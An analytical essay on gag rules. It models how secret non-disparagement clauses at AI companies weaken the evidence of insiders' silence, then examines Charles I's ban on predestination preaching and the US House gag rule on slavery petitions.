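When an insider is free to speak, her silence is evidence that the company has no serious problem, because she would probably have spoken up about one. If she is gagged, her silence is almost no evidence, and a listener who knows about the gag lowers the estimated chance of a serious problem only from 20% to 18.4%. A listener who doesn't know about the gag lowers it to 4.8%. Among the 980 companies whose gagged insiders stay silent, that listener expects about 47 to have a serious problem, but 180 do.

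Making the gag even-handed would not help her. If it also forbade the insider to say that the model was safe, the numbers in the table would stay the same, because the insiders in this example never say that anyway. If staff at safe companies would otherwise have vouched for them, a gag would also hurt those companies somewhat. But management can usually vouch for its own product, and it doesn't want to publish insiders' warnings.

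The example is deliberately simple, and a company could fairly object that staff sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose insiders who are free to speak wrongly warn of danger at one safe company in ten. Their silence would still lower the chance of a problem to about 5.3%, but a warning would no longer prove that there is one, because 80 of the 240 warnings would be mistaken. A company might reasonably worry about those mistaken warnings.

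Most companies also have more than one insider. If five gagged people knew of the problem and each independently had a 10% chance of speaking, the chance of at least one warning would be about 41%. But colleagues who signed the same contract and fear the same penalty are unlikely to decide independently, so the true figure would probably be lower.

### Why a hidden clause does most damage

Suppose an inspector examines any company whose chance of a serious problem seems above 10%. If insiders are free to speak, she inspects the 160 companies they warn her about and misses 40 problems. If she knows insiders are gagged, she has to inspect all 1,000 companies, which is expensive, but she finds every problem. If the gag is secret, she inspects the 20 companies where someone speaks up anyway, trusts the other 980 and misses 180 problems.

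An open gag can do harm too. An inspector whose budget let her act only when the chance of a problem was above 25% would miss the same 180 problems whether or not she knew about the gag. But if she knew, she would at least realise that silence was weak evidence that nothing was wrong, and she could ask for a larger budget.

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news. Suppose ten used cars are graded from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), and each owner has a free inspection report that nobody can forge. If buyers assume that any car with a hidden report is average, or 5.5, the owners of cars graded 6 to 10 will show their reports. The remaining cars average only 3, so the owners of the 4 and the 5 show theirs. The owners of the 3 and then the 2 do the same for the same reason, until only the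 worst car's report is hidden and buyers can infer its grade.

If AI companies were like these owners, gagging their staff would gain them little, because customers would assume the worst of any company that did not publish its safety tests, whatever its engineers were allowed to say. But the result holds only if showing the report costs nothing and buyers know it exists, can trust it and think hard about why a seller has not shown it. Customers of an AI company often do not know which tests it has run. The company may also have legitimate reasons for withholding results, such as security or trade secrets. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when buyers cannot tell whether a seller has any information, sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for sellers who have no information.

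A seller's silence suggests bad news, because sellers want to reveal good news. A worried engineer wants to reveal bad news, so her silence suggests that there is none. Both inferences fail if something else explains the silence, such as a gag. A listener who knows about the gag can allow for it. An engineer who answers "I have signed something and cannot comment" reveals nothing about the model, but she warns the listener not to be reassured by her silence. She cannot give that warning if her agreement forbids her to mention the clause itself, as OpenAI's exit agreement reportedly did.

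Secret clauses also hurt companies that have none. Suppose half of all companies gag their insiders and outsiders cannot tell which. A careful listener would put the chance of a problem at any silent company at about 12%, which is too low for the companies with a gag and too high for the others. A company whose staff may speak freely therefore has good reason to announce it, and if enough companies did so, people would begin to suspect the rest. But the announcement is credible only if employees can contradict it. If a clause forbids staff to admit that it exists, management could claim that staff are free to speak, and any employee who corrected the claim would breach the clause.

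## Laud's ban on preaching about predestination, 1626–1640

Charles I's ban on disputing predestination was public, unlike OpenAI's exit agreement. Under the 1628 version, every minister who took over a parish had to read it, as S. R. Gardiner recounts in his *History of England*. Churchgoers could therefore find out why their preacher had stopped explaining whom God had chosen.

Historians have argued for about fifty years over whether the king opposed the customary doctrine, and how well the ban tests the claim about the status quo depends on the answer.

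### Whose ban it was

The name "Laud's ban" is misleading because the orders came from the king, and because Laud was only a bishop of the second rank when Charles issued his proclamation in June 1626. Clarke, in a study of the English Reformation, lists his later promotions to Bath and Wells in 1626, the Privy Council (the king's body of advisers) in 1627, and London in 1628. George Abbot, a Calvinist and so on the side that the ban supposedly harmed, remained Archbishop of Canterbury, the most senior clergyman in England, until he died in August 1633, about halfway through the ban. News of his death reached court on 4 August, and the king gave Laud the post on the 6th, according to the diary entry at the head of Sharpe (1983), *Archbishop Laud*.

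Laud was still involved in the policy. The nineteenth-century church historian Philip Schaff wrote in *The Elizabethan Articles*, a chapter on the website Bible Hub, that Charles issued the 1628 declaration on Laud's advice. As bishop of London, Laud also enforced it in the capital. At his trial in the 1640s he maintained that he had only carried out the king's wishes. He had a motive to say so, since he was trying to avoid execution, but some modern historians, including Julian Davies in *The Caroline Captivity of the Church*, also give Charles the larger role.

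### What the orders forbade

In the *Proclamation for the establishing of the Peace and Quiet*, Charles blamed the quarrel on "sharp and indiscreet" handling by some on each side, and said he feared Catholics would profit from it. His order against "new inventions, or opinions" covered writing, preaching, printing and "conferences". He told bishops to "reclaim and repress" offenders and promised to punish a few as a warning to the rest.

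This text bans new opinions rather than discussion of a subject, and it favours neither Calvinists nor Arminians by name. A preacher could go on teaching whatever the Church had already established, so the order's effect depended on what that was, which the two sides disputed. The order silenced Arminians if the Church was Calvinist, but if the Church had never committed itself, a Calvinist who insisted on his own reading was the innovator. Charles left the bishops, whom he appointed, to decide which opinions were new.

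The 1628 declaration comes closer to silencing both sides equally. Charles ordered that "all further curious search be laid aside" and that everyone take each of the Thirty-nine Articles in its "literal and grammatical sense". The text, which the Hanover Historical Texts Project reproduces, made it an offence to hold or allow a public disputation in the universities, so the head of a college could be punished for what a colleague said.

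The declaration's wording is viewpoint-neutral on the disputed points, but it also requires everyone to profess the Articles, and the seventeenth is about predestination. That article affirms that God chose some people for salvation before the world began, but leaves open whether he chose them because he foresaw their faith. A minister who read it aloud was obeying the king, but he might break the law if he explained what it meant, and it was hard to know at what point an explanation became an offence.

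The ban did not bind everyone equally, because Charles kept the power to reopen the debate. The bishops and clergy could still deliberate on doctrine in convocation, their national assembly, but only if he gave them a licence under his seal. Schaff thought the real aim was to check Calvinism, and he noted that Arminians praised the declaration for its moderation.

### A bishop who thought he had obeyed

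John Davenant, bishop of Salisbury, had represented England at the Synod of Dort, the international church assembly of 1618–19 that condemned Arminian teaching. He preached on predestination before the king at Whitehall in Lent, probably in 1630, although *Davenant, John*, an entry in an old biographical dictionary, gives the year as 1631. The entry draws on a letter from Davenant to his friend Dr Ward.

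As soon as Davenant finished preaching, someone told him that the king was displeased, because the king had forbidden anyone to meddle with the question "one way or other". Davenant answered that he had preached only the received doctrine of the seventeenth article. The reply was that nobody disputed the doctrine, but the king had ordered that these questions should not be debated. Davenant said he had understood the order to forbid only new questions and new interpretations, and that he had offered neither.

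Two days later Davenant appeared before the Privy Council. Samuel Harsnett, Archbishop of York and an opponent of Calvinist teaching on predestination, spoke against him for nearly half an hour. Davenant asked Harsnett to charge him point by point, and asked the council to show him the clause he had broken. Nobody produced the declaration or cited any words from it. The councillors told him only that the king wanted these high questions left alone for the peace of the Church. Davenant said he was sorry to have misunderstood and promised to conform, and they let him go.

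He later met the king and kissed his hand, but never regained favour at court. According to Neal, an eighteenth-century historian of the Puritans who took their side, Charles told him at that meeting that the doctrine was too big for the people's understanding and that he would not allow discussion of it in the pulpit.

Davenant's letter shows him in a good light, but he had no obvious reason to invent the argument about the clause. If his account is right, the council enforced a wider rule than the one the king had published. The published text arguably let a preacher restate the article, but the council's rule required him to avoid the subject. An Arminian bishop who preached on predestination would have broken that rule too. But Davenant lost the chance to teach what he regarded as settled doctrine, while a clergyman who thought predestination unsuitable for sermons lost nothing he wanted.

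### London pulpits

Neal reports that soon afterwards Madye, a lecturer at Christ Church in London, came before the High Commission, the church court that tried such offences. The court barred him from preaching anywhere in the diocese of London because he had disobeyed the declaration by preaching on predestination. Neal names others who got into trouble, including Cornelius Burges.

A list of Calvinist offenders doesn't prove that the court was biased. If nine in ten of the clergy who preached on predestination were Calvinists, a fair court would punish nine Calvinists for every Arminian. To show bias, a historian has to find Arminians who broke the rule and went unpunished.

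In *Predestination and Political Conflict in Laud's London*, Como (2003) concludes that Laud, in enforcing the king's orders as bishop of London, attacked Calvinists while apparently leaving their opponents untouched. Laud mostly relied on quiet threats and harassment, because by 1629 Londoners connected predestination with complaints about the king's government, and open persecution would have been dangerous. Quiet pressure leaves fewer records than trials do, so a historian who counted only formal punishments could easily find the policy milder and fairer than the London clergy did.

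The case of Richard Montagu, whose anti-Calvinist books had helped start the quarrel, is more mixed. Charles suppressed one of them, *Appello Caesarem*, in January 1629, but he had made Montagu bishop of Chichester the previous summer. Both Montagu and Davenant incurred the king's formal disapproval, but only Montagu had received a bishopric from him, so clergymen hoping for promotion could infer which side he favoured.

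### Yorkshire and the printing presses

The ban was less effective outside London. Bullett's *Preaching Predestination and Pastoral Ministry in the Caroline Parish* studies two Calvinist brothers, Hugh and Henry Ramsden, successive vicars of Halifax in Yorkshire. In the late 1620s Hugh had taught predestination to an ordinary country parish, borrowing from Davenant's commentary on one of St Paul's letters but leaving out the harder scholarship. He presented the doctrine as a comfort.

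Henry succeeded him and had to deal with Richard Neile, the archbishop of York, who was close to Laud and had given Laud some of his early posts. Neile's chancellor told the parish to pull down the galleries where people sat to hear sermons. Henry and his churchwardens bought 29 books of gold leaf and more than 400 stars to decorate the chancel, the part of the church around the altar, and paid a large bill for the chancellor's stay at an inn. Some of the galleries were still standing a year after the deadline. The pulpit stayed in the middle of the church, and Henry remained vicar until he died. In Sheffield, by contrast, the authorities forced out a vicar who would not conform.

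Bullett interprets the stars and gold leaf as a bargain that preserved Calvinist preaching. This seems likely, although the officials' recorded demands were about furniture, not predestination. After Henry's death, the London minister John Goodwin had four of Henry's sermons printed, even though Goodwin had just been in trouble with the bishop of London for preaching on predestination. The ban was far from complete, since Calvinist sermons were still preached in Halifax and sold in London bookshops.

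Books generally needed a licence to be printed lawfully, and senior clergymen's chaplains did much of the licensing. Peter White's chapter *The personal rule, 1629–1640* (1992) points out that Abbot and Laud shared responsibility for licensing until 1633, and that Abbot's chaplains gave most of the approvals. William Prynne, a Puritan lawyer, boasted of exposing a book that presented the first English Protestants as Arminians, and White takes the affair as evidence that licensing was hardly suppressing Calvinism. But according to Prynne, one of Laud's chaplains had licensed the book, so the affair also suggests that an author's chances depended on which chaplain read the manuscript.

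Anthony Milton's *Licensing, Censorship, and Religious Orthodoxy in Early Stuart England* (1998) finds that all parties in the Church tried to control religious printing, and rejects a simple picture of government control. A licenser's influence lay partly in deciding which opinions appeared respectable and mainstream in print. *Control of Religious Printing in Early Stuart England*, published by Boydell & Brewer, compares the publications of the Calvinist Thomas Taylor and the Arminian Thomas Jackson, and samples religious books from 1607, 1617, 1627 and 1637. It treats Laud's licensers as a real influence on what counted as orthodox.

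William Twisse published a Calvinist reply to Jackson in Amsterdam in 1631. Abbot's chaplains were still licensing books in London that year, so the place of printing does not prove that a censor had refused to license it. After 1633, Calvinist authors no longer had an archbishop who supported them.

### The Commons and the charge of innovation

Many members of the House of Commons did not regard the declaration as neutral. When Parliament met in January 1629, the House gave religion precedence over all other business and formed itself into a committee to consider "Popery and Arminianism", according to the journal on British History Online. In the House of Commons' *Resolutions on Religion*, dated 24 February, a sub-committee said that members had warned the king in the previous session about attempts to change the nation's religion, and that they were now experiencing what they had feared.

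On 2 March the House of Commons went further and declared in a Protestation that anyone who brought in religious innovation, or tried to spread popery or Arminianism, would count as "a capital enemy to this Kingdom and Commonwealth". It applied the same phrase to anyone who advised collecting certain customs duties without Parliament's consent. Charles dissolved Parliament that month and ruled without one for eleven years.

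Charles and the Commons both claimed to be defending the status quo, but they accused different people of innovating in doctrine. The king had promised in 1626 not to admit "the least innovation", and the Commons thought Arminianism was the innovation. The Commons wanted to silence the Arminians, not to have an open debate, so an Arminian clergyman could reasonably have preferred the king's ban to what the Commons wanted.

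The dissolution of Parliament made the ban more useful to the king. Laymen who objected to his bishops had lost the only national assembly where they could say so, and Charles could keep choosing bishops without explaining himself to anyone.

### Tyacke and his critics

Until the 1970s, historians usually told the story as a long struggle between a conservative Church and radical Puritans. Tyacke (1973) argued instead that Puritans and bishops had shared a Calvinist view of salvation under Elizabeth I and James I, and that the innovators were the Arminians who rose to power under Charles. On this account, what earlier historians had called a Puritan revolution was a Calvinist counter-revolution. Tyacke relied on the Thirty-nine Articles and especially the Lambeth Articles of 1595. Lake, Hardman Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Introduction*, recall how quickly his argument entered the textbooks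 and describe the shared belief in predestination as having tied many Puritans to the Church.

If Tyacke is right, the declaration served a minority that already had influence with the king. Most of the clergy disagreed with this minority, so it could not easily have won an open argument among them. Once the declaration closed the subject, opponents could not denounce the minority from the pulpit, and its members could advance through royal appointments without winning that argument.

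Peter White rejects nearly all of this. He finds a broad range of opinion in the Church, with no single group holding the middle ground, and thinks polemicists such as Prynne largely created the picture of two hostile camps. He sees the orders of the 1620s as an honest attempt to calm a controversy that the Synod of Dort and the Thirty Years War had inflamed, and he thinks the authorities enforced them fairly. In *Arminianism and the court, 1625–1629* (1992), he questions whether Charles and his court were committed to Arminianism at all. He thinks the rules on ceremonies and the position of altars were the more divisive issue in the 1630s, and finds that by 1640 even Parliament no longer cared much about Arminianism.

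Sharpe and Davies disagree with Tyacke for other reasons. Sharpe focuses on Laud's conduct and, like White, thinks historians have wrongly blamed Arminians for the religious divisions of the 1640s. Davies presents Laud as essentially conservative and traces the changes to Charles, who had an exalted and very personal idea of his role as head of the Church. Davies therefore gives less weight to Arminian doctrine and more to the constitutional question of how much a king could order on his own authority.

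Tyacke complained in *Anglican Attitudes* (1996) that for centuries some Church of England writers, embarrassed by how radical the Reformation had been, had recast their Church as a moderate middle way, and that historians such as White and Sharpe were now supporting them. This may explain the rival account's appeal, but it doesn't show that the account is wrong. Tyacke's more specific objections, about how his critics had read theological works and diocesan records, could settle part of the dispute.

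The two sides are partly answering different questions. White's best evidence, such as the ban's even-handed wording and the king's evident dislike of quarrels, concerns what Charles intended, while Como's evidence from London concerns what happened to the clergy. Charles could have sincerely wanted peace and still imposed it mainly on one side. White and Como disagree directly about whether enforcement was fair. Como's study is hard to dismiss for London, but Halifax is a reason not to assume the same of the whole country.

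White's account also makes it hard to call the ban neutral in effect. He says that, so far as people disagreed about predestination, they disagreed partly about whether the clergy should preach it. Although the ban mentioned neither side, it settled that disagreement by giving those who wanted less preaching on the subject what they wanted.

### Which status quo the ban protected

On Tyacke's account, the ban helped to undo the status quo. Calvinism was the prevailing doctrine, but the people who controlled appointments, discipline and many of the licences wanted a different one, so an order to stop arguing favoured them and weakened Calvinism. The ban was only part of the cause, since Charles could have promoted Arminians without it, but it made the promotions harder to oppose.

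On White's account, there was no Calvinist monopoly for the ban to overturn, and the ban's aim was close to neutral. This account also gives little support to the idea that such bans entrench the status quo, because opinion in the Church was already too varied for any one view to count as the established doctrine. The ban did help to preserve the wording of the Thirty-nine Articles, and the Church of England still prints the declaration with them. But both sides could accept that wording, so preserving it did very little to settle their dispute.

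Either way, the simple claim that a neutrally worded ban protects the status quo needs changing. In 1630s England, the king and his bishops controlled most means of influence other than argument, and they could use them to keep the Church as it was or to change it.

War with the Scots left Charles short of money, and in November 1640 he had to summon the Long Parliament. It arrested Laud within weeks and abolished the High Commission in 1641. That same year, a Cambridge press printed Davenant's answer to Samuel Hoard, who had attacked the Calvinist doctrine of damnation. In 1643 Parliament called an assembly of clergy to Westminster to reform the Church. William Twisse, whose reply to Jackson had been published in Amsterdam, presided over it.

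## The House gag rule on slavery petitions, 1836–1844

The US House of Representatives had to vote repeatedly for its gag rule on slavery petitions, whereas Charles I could ban disputes over predestination without anyone's consent. The House record therefore shows who supported the rule, how its wording changed and when it lost its majority.

### From a ban on a subject to a ban on one side

The House could already dispose of petitions it disliked by referring them to a committee, printing them and then ignoring them. In December 1835 it dismissed an antislavery petition from Maine more abruptly, laying it on the table without printing it, according to Jenkins and Stewart (2003) in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*. This did not satisfy James Henry Hammond of South Carolina, a protégé of Senator John C. Calhoun. Two days later he moved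 that the House refuse even to receive the next such petition.

After two months of argument, Henry Pinckney, also of South Carolina, proposed a compromise. Vice President Martin Van Buren, who was trying to hold the northern and southern wings of the Democratic Party together, backed it. A committee under Pinckney took all the petitions and reported three resolutions in May 1836. One held that the Constitution gave Congress no power over slavery in the states, and another that Congress should leave slavery in the District alone.

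The third resolution, the gag rule, required the House to lay on the table, without printing or referral, every paper "relating in any way, or to any extent whatever" to slavery or its abolition, and barred any further action on those papers (text in National Constitution Center, *The Gag Rules (1835-1840)*). The House passed it on 26 May by 117 votes to 68.

The gag rule's wording was viewpoint-neutral. The House would have tabled a Virginia planter's petition to protect slavery as well as a Quaker's petition to abolish it. But planters had little reason to petition, since the law already protected slavery. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter notes in Good Authority that almost all the slavery petitions the House gagged were antislavery.

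The House also passed companion resolutions that answered the petitioners in the slaveholders' favour, so it took a side before closing the discussion. The committee said it wanted to end "agitation" and restore public calm. Holmes gives this sort of reason for shelving a divisive question, but the committee meant the abolitionists' agitation.

The strongest defenders of slavery still thought Pinckney had conceded too much, because his rule let members present the petitions. Other South Carolinians in the House called him a traitor, and he lost his seat that autumn. Over the next four years the House adopted four more versions of the rule.

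| Date | Proposer | Vote | Papers covered | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1836 | Pinckney, South Carolina | 117–68 | Anything relating to slavery or its abolition | Tabled |
| January 1837 | Hawes, Kentucky | 129–69 | The same | Tabled |
| December 1837 | Patton, Virginia | 122–74 | Anything touching abolition, or the buying, selling or transfer of slaves | Tabled |
| December 1838 | Atherton, New Hampshire | 126–78 | Anything relating to slavery or its abolition | Tabled |
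| January 1840 | Johnson, Maryland | 114–108 | Requests to abolish slavery or the slave trade between states | Refused |

Patton's version, transcribed in DocsTeach's *The "Gag Rule" Resolution*, covered slightly fewer kinds of paper than Pinckney's, but it named the states and territories as well as the District. A petition about some other aspect of slavery might have fallen outside it. It was still neutral on abolition, because it covered petitions against abolition as well as petitions for it.

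Atherton's version used neutral wording about petitions, but it began by declaring that any attempt by Congress to abolish slavery in the District or the territories violated the Constitution. Members who voted for it were therefore endorsing the slaveholders' reading of the Constitution as well as silence about that reading. Democratic leaders had sought out a New Englander to propose it.

Pinckney's resolution applied to petitions on the subject of slavery, whichever side they took. Johnson's version, adopted less than four years later, was openly one-sided. It refused any paper "praying the abolition of slavery" but left the House free to receive a petition that praised slavery or asked for its extension.

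The change drove away many of the gag's northern supporters. In December 1838, 81% of the northern Democrats who voted backed Atherton's version, but in January 1840 only 51% backed Johnson's. Jenkins and Stewart attribute a loss of about twenty votes to the refusal even to receive petitions, which seemed a plainer attack on the right to petition. Some members may also have objected to the one-sided wording, but the House adopted both changes in a single vote, so their effects cannot be separated using the vote totals.

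The slaveholders gave up neutral wording as soon as they had the votes, so they evidently did not need it. In 1836 it was probably useful because it let northern Democrats support the rule as a way of keeping the peace.

### How the House enforced the rule

Only a member could present a petition to the House. The House set aside the first thirty days of each session, and every Monday after that, for petitions. The Speaker called the states in order from north to south, and members rose to present the petitions their constituents had sent.

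Under the versions of the gag rule in force before 1840, a member could announce an antislavery petition, but it was then tabled automatically, with no motion or debate required. If a member was unsure whether the rule covered a paper, he could ask the Speaker to decide, and the House could overrule the decision.

The order in which the House called on states for petitions gave southern members a practical reason to want the rule. New England came early, so every quarrel over a Massachusetts petition delayed the members from Georgia, who had their own petitions to present on matters such as pensions and roads.

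Until 1840 the rule also lapsed after each session, leaving a gap until the House renewed it. On 26 December 1836 the Speaker, James K. Polk, ruled that Pinckney's resolution had expired with the previous session. Members could again present antislavery petitions until 18 January, when the House adopted the same text on Albert Hawes's motion. In December 1837 William Slade of Vermont used the gap to request a committee to draft a bill abolishing slavery in the District. Southern members walked out to confer, and the House passed Patton's resolution the next day. In 1838 Democratic leaders acted before any provocation. Atherton offered his resolutions on 11 December, and the House adopted the gag on the 12th.

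Johnson's standing rule, known as Rule 21, did not have to be renewed each session as the earlier gag resolutions did. Opponents now needed a majority to remove the gag, and winning a majority on one day was not enough.

In June 1841 the House voted 121 to 95 to adopt its old rules without the gag. A week later it voted 104 to 102 to reconsider. Two days after that it postponed all petitions for the rest of the session and kept the old rules, including the gag, Rule 21. The Whigs, the main opponents of the Democrats, had just won the House for the first time, and their leaders wanted to stop arguing about procedure and pass a bankruptcy law.

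A committee under John Quincy Adams drafted new rules that omitted the gag, and in February 1844 the House voted 106 to 86 against putting it back. The next day a member from Alabama moved to table all the new rules, and his motion passed 88 to 87. The old rules therefore stayed in force, which kept the gag in place for another nine months. Some members may have disliked other parts of Adams's draft, but the episode shows how much the gag benefited from staying in force by default when the House failed to agree on new rules.

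### Adams, Giddings and the motions to censure them

Adams attacked the gag on the day the House adopted it. When the clerk called his name for the vote, he declared that the resolution violated the Constitution, House rules and his constituents' rights. Other members shouted "Order!" as he sat down. The next day he moved to amend the House Journal, the official record of its proceedings. Adams was not an abolitionist, as Gruberg points out, though he opposed the spread of slavery to new territories. He fought mainly for the right to petition, which let him speak for many northerners who did not want to join an antislavery society.

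John Quincy Adams's favourite method was to ask the Speaker, one petition at a time, whether the rule covered it. He could describe each petition as he asked, so the House heard what the petitioners wanted before it could refuse to hear it.

On 6 February 1837, Adams said he had a paper from 22 slaves and asked whether it came under the rule. Southern members were furious, and Waddy Thompson of South Carolina moved that the Speaker censure him for "gross disrespect" to the House. Gruberg describes the paper as a petition for emancipation, but Adams told the House that it asked for the opposite. If so, the rule as then worded would have applied to it just as it did to an abolitionist's petition. The members who wanted to censure Adams reacted to who had signed the paper before they knew which side it took.

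Thompson's motion failed. The House then refused the petition and resolved that slaves had no right to petition it. The gag rule itself had not restricted who could petition.

The second attempt to punish Adams went worse for his opponents. In January 1842 he presented a petition from 46 citizens of Haverhill, Massachusetts, who asked Congress to dissolve the Union peacefully. Rule 21 did not cover the petition because it did not ask for abolition. Thomas Marshall of Kentucky moved to censure Adams, who had the right to defend himself and held the floor for most of two weeks, talking about slavery, the slaveholders' power and the right of petition. On 7 February the House gave up and tabled the motion by 106 votes to 93.

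Williams recounts in *Freedom Of Speech Within Congressional Debates* that Henry Wise of Virginia, one of Adams's most persistent opponents, called him "the archest enemy of Southern slavery that ever existed". Adams was a former president in his seventies with a safe seat, so his survival is weak evidence of what a less famous member could risk.

Six weeks later, the House censured Joshua Giddings, an antislavery Whig from Ohio, by 125 to 69, without letting him speak in his defence. In November 1841, slaves aboard the American ship *Creole* had seized it and sailed to the Bahamas, where the British authorities freed most of them. Giddings offered resolutions arguing that they had broken no American law. His resolutions did not ask for abolition either, so Rule 21 did not forbid them. Like the Privy Council in Davenant's case, the House suppressed more speech than its written rule required.

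Giddings resigned and ran for his seat again. In April his constituents re-elected him by 7,469 votes to 393, and he returned to the House in May. Censure carried no fine and did not bar anyone from office, so it could do little to a member whose voters agreed with him. It could still frighten members in closely divided districts into silence, which the record would not show.

### How the Senate avoided a fight

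The Senate faced the same petitions but never adopted a gag rule. Calhoun wanted it to refuse to receive them, but in March 1836 it voted 36 to 10 against him. It then voted 34 to 6 to accept a proposal from James Buchanan of Pennsylvania to receive the petitions but reject their requests without considering them.

According to the U.S. Senate, senators developed a less direct method, voting on whether to take up the question of receiving a petition rather than on whether to receive it. If they declined, they neither accepted nor refused the petition. This allowed a Pennsylvania senator to tell his constituents that he had never voted against their right to petition, and a Georgia senator to tell his that the Senate had not considered abolition.

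The petitioners got no further in the Senate than in the House. But the Senate's procedure was confusing and gave the abolitionists no single rule to campaign against. *Meaning of the right of petition*, a study of northern opinion about the gag, calls the Senate's practice of receiving and rejecting petitions successful.

The two chambers received petitions from the same people in the same years but had different rules, so comparing them is the closest the episode comes to an experiment. On that evidence, an obscure procedure can shut out a request as completely as an open ban while provoking much less resistance. The comparison is flawed, however, because the chambers also differed in other ways. Petitioners had long sent more of their petitions to the House, and the Senate had no equivalent of Adams. State legislatures chose senators, so angry voters could not remove them directly.

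### The petition campaign

In the summer of 1835, the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed pamphlets to southern citizens, hoping to persuade them that slavery was a sin. Southern postmasters confiscated and destroyed the pamphlets, and the Society's leaders turned their main effort to petitioning Congress.

Accounts of what followed often confuse petitions with signatures, though one petition might carry a single name or several thousand. Pinckney's committee counted 176 petitions with about 34,000 signatures in the winter of 1835–36. The Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society gave figures of at least 500 petitions and between 75,000 and 100,000 signatures. The committee had a reason to report low numbers, and the society had a reason to report high ones.

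Popular histories say that abolitionists sent Congress more than 130,000 petitions in 1837–38 about slavery in the District of Columbia alone. The figure is almost certainly a count of signatures, because 130,000 petitions with 100 names each would have carried 13 million names, and the US population in 1840 was about 17 million.

The best count of petitions about slavery sent to the House comes from Carpenter and Moore's *When Canvassers Became Activists* (2014). They looked for every surviving petition from 1833 to 1845 and, according to their appendix, spent seven years collecting the data in person because nobody had digitised the papers. They found 8,647 petitions averaging about 100 signatures each, or roughly 860,000 signatures in total. Far fewer people signed, since many signed several petitions.

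Only 159 of the petitions that Carpenter and Moore found came from the two Congresses that sat between 1833 and early 1837, while 5,437 came from the Congress of 1837 to 1839, the first elected after the gag. The number fell to 1,601 in the next Congress, then to 809, and then to 665 in the Congress that repealed the rule.

The early petition count looks too low, so the apparent increase of more than thirtyfold under the gag is probably overstated. Pinckney's committee alone counted 176 petitions in one winter, more than Carpenter and Moore found for the whole four years, probably because some early papers have disappeared. Even the Massachusetts society's estimate of 500 would imply a very large increase.

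The gag became a grievance in its own right, as OpenAI's exit terms later did among its staff. More than a fifth of the petitions, 1,852 of them, concerned the gag itself. In February 1838 the women of Brookline, Massachusetts, wrote that they had learned "with astonishment and alarm" of Patton's resolution and demanded its immediate repeal (DocsTeach, *Petition Praying that the Gag Rule be Rescinded*).

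Women had a special reason to object to the gag rule because they could not vote, and many regarded petitions as their only voice in national politics. The historian Susan Zaeske, on whose work Carpenter and Moore draw, finds that women petitioned in greater numbers after the gag, partly to protest losing that voice and partly to keep pressing politicians. They also hoped to change minds at home. A canvasser who persuaded a woman to sign often had to persuade her husband or father as well, so canvassing spread the argument against slavery within households even if the House never read the petitions.

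Carpenter and Moore tested how effective these women were as canvassers. They compared petitions that only women had signed with other petitions from the same town or county in the same Congress. Women usually collected the signatures on women-only petitions in this period. If the comparison had not been limited to the same place and Congress, it might only have shown that women canvassed in more antislavery towns.

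Women's petitions carried 76 more signatures on average, against a baseline of about 85. A few very large petitions accounted for much of the gap. When Carpenter and Moore excluded petitions with more than 1,000 names, the gap fell to 42 signatures, which is still substantial.

Canvassing for petitions was slow and often unpleasant. Deborah Weston, who canvassed in Massachusetts in 1840, reckoned that she walked 21 miles a week. Her letter to her sister Anne suggests why the gag was such a useful issue. She could get only 25 names for one women's petition but had already collected 82 for a women's petition against the gag, and hardly anyone refused to sign the men's version.

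Weston's experience may not have been typical. Across the sample, petitions about the gag had about 13 fewer signatures than comparable petitions on other subjects. In some towns the gag may have been easier to oppose than slavery, or canvassers may have carried the gag petition to people who had already signed another petition.

The numbers also don't prove that the gag alone caused the surge. In 1837 Sarah and Angelina Grimké, sisters from a slaveholding family in South Carolina, toured the North giving antislavery lectures and urging women to canvass. The Society was also growing quickly before the gag rule. It had more than 400 local chapters by 1835, two years after its founding. Jenkins and Stewart report 1,350 chapters in 1838 and more than 2,000 in 1840, with 200,000 members. The gag probably contributed to this growth, but the movement did not depend on it to grow.

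The later fall in petitions is just as hard to interpret. The stricter rule of 1840 may finally have discouraged people, but the American Anti-Slavery Society also split that year, many activists moved into electoral politics, and petitions the House refused to receive may have been less likely to survive in its files.

### Why the House repealed the rule

On 3 December 1844 Adams moved again to rescind the gag rule. A member from Mississippi tried to table the motion, as others had done successfully, and lost by 104 to 80. The House then repealed the rule by 108 to 80.

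In *Causal inference and American political development* (2019), Jenkins and Stewart conclude that popular pressure had become so strong by 1844 that many northern Democrats broke with their party. Northern Democrats had been a vital part of the majority for the gag, but in 1844 they cast 55 of the 108 votes for repeal, while 29 northern Democrats voted to keep the rule. In December 1842, 72% of northern Democrats had voted to protect it. If the same share had done so in 1844, the gag would have survived by about 111 votes to 77.

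In an earlier draft, Jenkins and Stewart compared key votes from every session between 1836 and 1844 to find out what had changed. They found that the majority shifted mainly because voters replaced members, rather than because members changed their minds. Northern Democrats new to the House favoured repeal by 51 to 21, while those who had served in the previous Congress opposed it by 8 to 4.

Twelve returning members is a small group, and because three-quarters of the House was new, nearly any change in 1844 would have come mostly from newcomers. The political scientist Scott Meinke gives more weight to members who changed their minds than Jenkins and Stewart do. Still, the newcomers and the veterans voted in opposite directions although they belonged to the same party and region, which suggests that the elections of 1842 and 1843 had brought in a different kind of northern Democrat.

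Some members did change their votes. Between the votes on the Pinckney and Hawes versions, which fell within one Congress, eight northern Democrats moved towards the gag and one moved away. Across the election that followed, six moved away and none moved towards it. Between Atherton's version and Johnson's, which were also separated by an election, ten moved away and none moved towards it. It seems that party leaders in Washington persuaded some members to support the gag, and that voters at home then turned members against it.

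That pattern broke down in the last Congress. Northern Democrats split 45 to 45 in December 1843, when Adams first tried to leave the gag out of the rules. By February 1844 they opposed it 56 to 32. Nine new members and one veteran who had voted to keep it in December changed sides within three months.

Jenkins and Stewart also measure how far each vote followed party lines. They use scores that place every member on two scales according to his voting record. One scale mostly separates the parties, and the other closely tracks votes on slavery, which divided North from South. For each vote they estimate how strongly each scale predicted support for the gag. If b₁ is the estimate for the party scale and b₂ the estimate for the regional scale, ignoring minus signs, then:

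angle = arctan(b₁ ÷ b₂)

An angle of 90 degrees means only party mattered, and zero means only region did. For Pinckney's resolution, the estimates were 3.47 for party and 0.78 for region, an angle of about 77 degrees. For the repeal, they were 5.31 and 3.47, an angle of about 57 degrees. The gag began as a Democratic measure and gradually became a southern one, which made it harder for a northern Democrat to defend as party loyalty.

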